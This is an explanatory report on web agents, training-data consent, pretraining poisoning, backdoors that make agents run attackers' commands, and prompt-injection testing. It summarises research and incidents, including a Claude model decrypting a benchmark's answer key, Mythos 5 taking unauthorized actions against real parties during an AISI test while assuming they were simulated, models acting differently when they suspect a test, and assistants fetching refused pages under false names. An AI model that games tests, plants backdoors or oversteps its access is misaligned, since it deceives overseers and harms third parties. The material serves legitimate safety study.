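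In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained models, which none of these three studies did. The team removed from FineWeb-Edu every document from sites that refused AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the text by 8%. They then trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) on the full dataset and another on the reduced one.

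Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5%, and the model trained without pages from publishers that had refused averaged 42.8%. A model trained without those pages or any from 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had refused, averaged 42.6%. Scores on individual tests were noisy. On one test the model with less data did better by more than five points, so the experiment could have missed a small loss.

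News matters little here partly because other sites republish it. In the full dataset, 0.354% of documents shared a 50-word passage with a New York Times page. Removing the sites that refuse, including the Times, reduced this only to 0.267%, leaving about three quarters of the overlapping documents in place.

The model trained without the refused pages did worse in narrower areas, at facts from tables and lists and at rejecting false claims written to fool language models. Fan and colleagues think newspaper articles help models reject such claims. In a longer training run, putting medical pages back raised scores on two sets of medical questions by 1.6 and 2.4 points.

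This is direct evidence that refusals can change a trained model, but it doesn't confirm the worry about misinformation and politics. Fan and colleagues didn't measure political slant, their models are tiny by current standards, and many more sites have refused since January 2025. For now, the results suggest that a developer can honor refusals with little loss in model performance, except in specialist fields, where licensing the text may be worth the money.

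Honoring publishers' consent signals fully means checking them again after the crawl. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes an openly published model whose developers applied sites' current rules for AI crawlers to text that Common Crawl had collected earlier. English lost more text than other languages, and sites refused GPTBot more than any other crawler.

### What planted pages can add

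Unlike a publisher whose refusal removes a site's pages from the training data, an attacker wants to get pages in. In research on these attacks, the usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the model reads a particular trigger. Ordinary tests don't reveal it because the model otherwise behaves normally.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each training set to make the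 model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens (word fragments), so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens that the largest model trained on. A share of 0.1% would have required about 155,000 such documents.

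So a bigger dataset doesn't dilute this kind of attack, and it gives the attacker more places to publish. But producing gibberish and switching from English to German, both of which Souly and colleagues tested, are easy behaviors to teach. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers didn't test whether either backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also put the documents straight into the training data, which an outsider can't do.

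Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often an outsider's text would get that far. They considered comments on other people's websites and simulated each step without posting anything:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. Spammers with automated tools can reach such numbers. The estimated rate may be too high, because some sites with comments would block automated posting. Advertisements were useless for this purpose because Common Crawl's copies of pages don't include the ads' text.

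Graf and colleagues also trained models on comments that favored one company over a competitor. When these comments made up 0.1% of the training text, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred that company in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 52.5% without them. After ordinary training as an assistant, the rates were almost the same, at 54.0% with the comments and 51.3% without. Smaller models kept more of the bias.

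A backdoor can be harder to remove. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted documents in pretraining data that would make an agent run an attacker's command on its user's computer. They then turned the models into agents with three rounds of clean training. The trigger was either a rare string, which the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, or ordinary text that can turn up in a user's own request.

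| Model size (parameters) | Rare string | Ordinary text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

These figures are the share of requests for which the agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries, so the rate for a single try is lower. The clean training barely weakened the backdoor, and the success rate rose with model size, the opposite of what Graf and colleagues found for company preferences. A likely reason is that clean training includes many ordinary comparisons and opinions but never the trigger, so it doesn't correct the backdoor.

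However, the planted text made up 0.1% of the total, or about 500,000 documents, more than ten times as many as the English-language Pravda pages researchers found in Common Crawl. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts only with the weaker trigger, and ran training once for each amount. With 2,500 documents, success fell from 20.0% to 1.4%. The figure of 250 therefore shouldn't be applied to agents that run commands. Nobody knows how few documents the stronger trigger would need, or what would happen in a model of current commercial size.

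Site owners who feed babble to crawlers usually aim instead to make the whole model worse, and for that the share of bad text does matter. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much worse a model predicts clean text when a share ε of its training text is corrupted. This damage roughly follows C × ε^a, where C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. A few hundred pages of babble in a collection of billions would make ε, and so the damage, extremely small.

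Deliberate poisoning by site owners also seems rare. Zhang and colleagues found that it made up 4.6% of the actions against AI discussed in the Reddit communities they studied. But developers can't rely on their filters to catch it. A trivial formatting change raised the share of maze pages that passed a standard filter from 16.4% to 91.9%.

### How an agent learns to resist

Filtering the training data doesn't protect an agent from a hostile page that it opens later. For that, developers use adversarial training, in which the agent practices on attacks made for the purpose. OpenAI described such a system for its browser ChatGPT Atlas in December 2025. It works in a loop:

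1. An attacker model receives a goal, such as getting the agent to send an email that the user didn't ask for, and writes a web page or message intended to achieve it.
2. A simulator runs the agent on that content with an ordinary user request and records what the agent thinks and does.
3. The attacker model reads the record and revises its attempt, usually several times. Developers reward it when the agent fails, so it gets better at finding weaknesses.
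4. Successful attacks become training cases. The agent now earns a reward for completing the user's request and ignoring the planted instruction.
5. The attacker model starts again on the retrained agent.

In one attack that OpenAI's system found, a planted email led the agent to send a resignation letter instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. In November 2025, Anthropic described a similar approach, in which it shows Claude instructions hidden in simulated web content during training and rewards the model for recognizing and refusing them. Both companies combine this with other defenses and say the problem isn't solved.

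An agent trained against an attacker model learns mainly from the attacks that model finds. Its protection can be uneven. GPT-5.2 resisted nearly all injected instructions but often acted on false data, and more rounds with the same kind of attack wouldn't close that gap. Developers would have to add false data and misleading evidence to the attacker's methods, and keep some types of attack out of training to test whether the agent's caution carries over to them.

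An agent can also become too suspicious. Web pages are full of instructions it must follow to do its job, such as "choose a date first" or "enter your booking code to see the cancellation terms". If it earned rewards only for refusing, it would learn to refuse these too. Training therefore needs to include harmless pages that closely resemble hostile ones, and to penalize the agent for abandoning the task on them. Persuasion is harder to train against than commands, because the right response to a doubtful review is to give it less weight, and a simulator can't easily score that.

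### When a publisher's wish looks like an attack

Suppose a news site puts a request in its articles that AI systems not summarize them, and a user asks for a summary. Adversarial training teaches models to ignore instructions like this one, which come from outside content and conflict with the user's request. Leading models already obey very few instructions in web pages, so the resistance that protects users probably also makes models ignore most refusals that site owners write there.

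Training agents to obey polite requests would be a poor solution, because a seller could politely ask them not to mention a competitor's lower price. It would help to separate requests about the publisher's own content from requests about what the agent tells its user or does for them. A publisher has a reasonable claim to decide only the first. Even then, the agent would have to work out who wrote a request, since a stranger could post a comment falsely refusing consent on the publisher's behalf.

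Software outside the model can handle much of this. Before a page reaches the model, the program that fetches it could check robots.txt and the page's headers for a signal such as `ai-input=no`, and stop if it finds one. Normally only someone who controls the site can set these signals, and a fixed code leaves almost no room for a hidden command. The model could then treat everything in the page as information rather than instructions. However, this approach would miss refusals in ordinary language, including terms of use that may count as a valid opt-out from AI training in some EU countries.

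Training on simulated pages avoids the question of consent, because the agent doesn't visit anyone's site. But some skills are hard to practice in simulation, so a developer may want to train an agent on the live web. These visits are hard to classify because the agent behaves as if it were working for a user, while the developer uses the results to train a model. A rule against GPTBot wouldn't match the agent's browser, and a refusal of AI training might or might not cover this kind of practice.

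The experiments on compliance with robots.txt tested crawlers and finished assistants, so they don't show whether agents in training obey consent signals. A site's logs wouldn't show this either, because a visit made during training looks like any other. The developer's choice of reward probably has the most influence on whether agents obey. If agents are rewarded only for finishing tasks, one that gets around a site's refusal will score higher than one that stops, and training will reinforce getting around refusals.

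## What follows for evaluating agents?

Tests of web agents can make an agent look worse or better than it is. On the live web, an agent may fail because sites block it, or succeed because it found the test's answers online. When a test measures resistance to malicious pages, a low attack success rate may mean only that the attacks were old or few, or that the agent recognized the test.

### A frozen web or the live one

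A developer can compare two agents by running both on a frozen copy of the web, a stored set of pages with a search engine that doesn't change. Both agents then get the same results for the same query, and another team can repeat the test a year later. On the live web, pages change between runs, and so do the undisclosed ranking methods of commercial search engines. If an agent scores three points higher in June than in March, it may have improved, or a useful page may have moved up the results.

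Fixed tests become worse at measuring how well agents search, because facts that an agent once had to look up end up in the training data of later models. The Decoder reports that when researchers took away eleven models' search tools, MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, OpenAI's benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, and Kimi K2.6 answered 62% in a Chinese version. The researchers' own benchmark, *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), keeps replacing its questions with ones about recent facts. This makes it a better test of searching, but it also makes scores from different years harder to compare.

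Frozen copies are also usually cleaner than the real web. Researchers tend to choose pages that support the answers, so a collection may contain few paid rankings, pop-ups or refusals. They can add hostile pages, as most experiments on steering content did, but then they test only the attacks they thought of.

Testing agents on the live internet can harm people outside the test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs it took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer enables internet access by default in such tests. An agent comparing hotels is much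 less dangerous, but it could still make a real booking.

A reasonable compromise is to compare models on a frozen copy of the web pages and then check whether the ranking holds on the live web. For the live runs, testers should start all the agents at about the same time and save every page they open.

### Sites that refuse the agent

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and two agents each complete 90% of the tasks whose pages they can open. If 20 of the tasks depend on sites that refuse AI agents, an agent that respects the refusals completes 72 tasks, while one that gets around them completes 90. A leaderboard that counts only completed tasks would rank the second agent 18 points higher because it ignored the site owners' wishes.

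Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is. It could be substantial, since about a fifth of popular sites refused requests identified as ChatGPT-User in October 2026, and some assistants have fetched disallowed pages under false names. Scores may also depend on where the agent runs, because a site may admit a browser on a home internet connection and block the same browser in a data center. Testers who don't check for blocks will mistake them for a lack of ability in the agent.

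Access to the web as a whole certainly matters to an agent's score. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. One agent's score roughly tripled when it could search.

### Answers that are already online

Some of that gain came from agents finding the test itself. AI researchers share benchmarks on Hugging Face, a platform for datasets and models, and other users sometimes repost them with the answers. Han and colleagues call it search-time contamination when an agent's search turns up clues from the test. They logged the sources of three Perplexity agents and flagged every question for which an agent had retrieved a Hugging Face copy of the benchmark.

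This happened for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.9% to 4.2% in the science test GPQA, and about 1% in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. In one case the agent dropped its own calculation and used the published answer. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%.

Even a fall of 15 percentage points on 3.4% of the questions would lower the total score by only about half a point (0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5), which matters only when two agents have nearly equal scores. But the check recognized only Hugging Face addresses. Other recent pages probably helped too, because scores on two of the benchmarks also fell when the researchers excluded all pages published after each benchmark's release, though some of those pages may have been ordinary sources.

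*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked the pages' contents as well as their addresses. The study had an open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, search the web while answering questions from six medical benchmarks. The agent found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions that many websites have copied.

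The paper reports that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. This figure seems to be the difference between the agent's score on a set of 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the questions in that set for which no suspicious address turned up (20.8%). The two groups of questions may differ in difficulty. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have raised its score by at most two points.

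Finding an answer doesn't always raise the score either. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from the MedQA benchmark, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. The agent Valyu found no MedQA answers, probably because it searches curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. Its leakage rate was 78% on a benchmark made from PubMed articles.

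In March 2026, Anthropic described a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 deliberately looked for the answers to BrowseComp, a benchmark that encrypts its answers so that an ordinary search doesn't reveal them. After a long, unsuccessful search on one question, the model inferred from the question's unusual structure that it might be part of a test, and then identified the benchmark. According to The Decoder, it then found the encryption method and key in public code and wrote a program to decrypt the answers. Its web tool couldn't process the encrypted file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

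flyingpenguin's blog post *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock* disputes that the model cracked anything, since the key was there to be found. That is a fair point about the encryption, but it makes the problem for testers worse. Encrypting answers with a publicly available key prevents accidental discovery, but it doesn't protect them from an agent that goes looking for them.

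Blocking one website isn't enough, so Han and colleagues recommend combining several filters, searching the logs for exact test questions, and publishing the filters along with the results. Many benchmarks include a marker string so that developers can exclude them from training data, but some people remove the marker when they repost a benchmark. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend private or newly generated questions, which are safer but harder for outsiders to check.

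### Pages that influence the test

Anyone who knows a benchmark's questions can publish pages about them. A company could post correct answers to raise its own agent's score, or a false answer key to lower a rival's. An agent that uses a published answer instead of its own calculation would presumably use a false one too. Both papers on contamination warn that people could manipulate tests this way, but neither reports observing it.

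Ordinary marketing could unintentionally distort a test. Suppose the task is to find the best office chair, and the testers build their answer key from the same search results that the agent sees. If a company paid to be ranked first, the testers may mark its chair as correct, and an agent that recognized the promotion and chose another chair would lose a point. With a frozen copy of the pages, the testers can at least examine them once and correct the key for every later run.

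### Attacks that adapt

Researchers first measured resistance to hostile pages with fixed sets of attacks, such as AgentDojo and WASP. These benchmarks let researchers compare agents and defenses, but a drop in the attacks' success rate may reflect developers' familiarity with the published attacks.

*MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by turning three newer tests of agents' abilities into tests of prompt injection: AppWorld, where an agent works as a personal assistant across several apps; VitaBench, which covers customer service; and Terminal-Bench, which covers command-line work. For each task, a model chose a harmful aim and a place where an outsider could plausibly add text. An attacker model then revised the text up to 12 times according to how the agent responded.

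The table gives some of the results on AppWorld for an agent built on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Defense | Attack success | Score on ordinary tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.0% | 82.5% |
| PromptArmor (detects injections) | 35.4% | 78.0% |
| MELON (detects injections) | 35.4% | 65.1% |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text) | 25.0% | 80.4% |
| DRIFT (changes how the agent works) | 22.9% | 70.5% |
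| CaMeL (changes how the agent works) | 0% | 33.7% |

PromptArmor, MELON and DRIFT had reported attack success near zero on tests such as AgentDojo, with little loss of performance. CaMeL stopped every attack here, but the agent's score on ordinary tasks fell by more than half. Problems in delivering the attack text to CaMeL may partly explain its perfect result.

Results also depend on which model writes the attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached only 29% because it often refused to write injections, while three other models reached at least 50%. A developer who uses a cautious model as the attacker will overestimate an agent's safety. On the other hand, these tests assume a strong attacker who may know how the defense works, and they count an attack as successful if the agent requests the harmful action, even if the action would have failed.

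Attackers can also adapt false evidence. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a frozen search environment and gave five Chinese models questions that require combining several facts. The attacker added a forged document to the search results. Over three rounds, a language model compared successful and failed attempts and rewrote the attacker's strategies. The researchers also updated the defense by describing the attacker's strategies to the agent.

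An attack counted as a success if the agent accepted the forged evidence, or if it found a contradiction it couldn't resolve and declined to answer.

| Attack | Before the defense update | After the defense update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed: swaps a key fact in a real document | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| Fixed method: writes a document to suit the question | 55.7% | 37.5% |
| Evolving, range over three rounds | 64.2% to 74.6% | 60.5% to 64.9% |

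The totals combine two very different outcomes, accepting false evidence and declining to answer. Averaged over all models and question sets, agents accepted false evidence in 26.7% of cases in the evolving attack's first round, compared with 51.1% under the stronger fixed attack. The evolving attack's first round still had the higher total because agents declined to answer in 47.9% of cases, compared with 4.7% under the fixed attack. For most users, a wrong answer is more harmful than no answer, so testers should report the two rates separately.

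The attacks also didn't grow steadily stronger. After the two defense updates, the next rounds of attacks regained only 2.4 and 4.7 percentage points. Some models benefited greatly from the descriptions. On one question set, GLM-5.1 answered correctly without being misled in 30% of cases before the update and 82% after. The study is good evidence that testing an agent only against fixed attacks can make it look safer than it is, but weaker evidence that attackers will keep succeeding once defenders know their methods.

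### One attempt or a hundred

Most studies report how often a single attempt succeeds, but an attacker can usually try again with another page or another user. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
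| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose 1% of attack pages always work on a certain agent and the rest never do. An attacker who shows the agent one randomly chosen page 100 times would have a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, while an attacker who shows it 100 different pages chosen at random would have a 63% chance. With pages written from the same template, the chance would fall in between.

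Attackers who learn from their failures can do better than the formula predicts. In the *MetaPI* experiments, attacks improved over the first few rounds before leveling off. A defender who notices the early attempts and blocks their source can lower the probability again.

The average number of agents a page misleads doesn't depend on whether the agents fail independently. If 100,000 agents read a page that works 1% of the time, it will mislead 1,000 of them on average, even if they all run on the same model and tend to fail together. For a company with many users, this average may be more useful than the probability that the page misleads at least one agent.

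Low rates are also hard to establish. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. In the earlier experiment on brand recommendations, none of 264 attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is an excellent result, but the true rate could still be about 1.1%. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

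### Agents that suspect a test

Testing an agent with a planted web page reveals its ordinary behavior only if the agent behaves as it would outside a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. That test wasn't about hostile web pages, but an invented shop or an oddly convenient instruction could easily raise the same suspicion.

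A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently as a result. Anthropic looked for such effects in its own audits by examining models' internal activity. In 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic does little to estimate how large these influences are or whether they make the model behave better or worse.

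A model that suspects a test may take more care with a suspicious page than it would for a real user, so the test would underestimate the risk. But a model may also act more recklessly because it thinks nothing is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI incident in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

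The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model says it believes it is in a simulation. Good behavior is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test. Testers could measure the effect of this suspicion by putting the same hostile text on an obviously artificial page and on a realistic copy of an ordinary page. If the agent resists the text much more often on the artificial page, tests on such pages probably underestimate how often the attack succeeds.

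### What a sound evaluation would report

The most informative evaluations run each task with and without an attack. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that work in a command line, with 40 tasks, 56 attack scenarios and 19 models. Attacks succeeded between 3.2% and 41.9% of the time, depending on the model. The benchmark also records where the agent encountered the planted text, such as in a file name or a program's output, which helps developers find the kind of content the agent acts on too readily.

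A web evaluation built this way would report task success on clean pages, task success when a hostile page is present, and attack success. If it reported attack success alone, an agent that did nothing would look perfectly safe. It should also report the scoring method. A language model that judged the *INFUSE* runs counted 19.6% of attacks as successful, while automatic checks of what had changed on the computer counted 15.4%.

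Testers should report at least two figures for attack success, one for a fixed set of attacks that allows comparison with other agents and one for an attacker that adapts. For both, they should state how many attempts the attacker had and whether those attempts used new pages or repeated the same one. They should also state the format in which the agent received the pages. Models follow planted instructions more often in plain text than in HTML, so a result for one format may not hold for a product that uses another.

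To measure false alarms, testers need harmless pages that resemble hostile ones. *MetaPI* distinguishes them by whether the writer has the authority to decide the matter. A job applicant may write in her résumé that she is a security expert, but she has no authority to tell the recruiter's agent to hire her. If the agent ignores her qualifications because they might be an attack, it has raised a false alarm, and the recruiter may miss a good candidate.

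Evaluations should score compliance with consent signals separately. Testers could put the same content on three small sites, one with no refusal, one whose robots.txt disallows the agent by name, and one with `ai-input=no`, and then check the server logs for the agent's requests. The site with no refusal would be the control, like the allowed pages in the earlier test of 12 assistants.

AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to an agent acting for a user, so testers should report how often an agent obeys each signal alongside the developer's stated policy. They should also record whether the agent tried again under another name after a refusal, and count tasks completed that way separately. If the agent stops at a refusal and tells the user why, testers could count the task as correctly handled, so that the agent doesn't lose points for respecting the site owner's decision.
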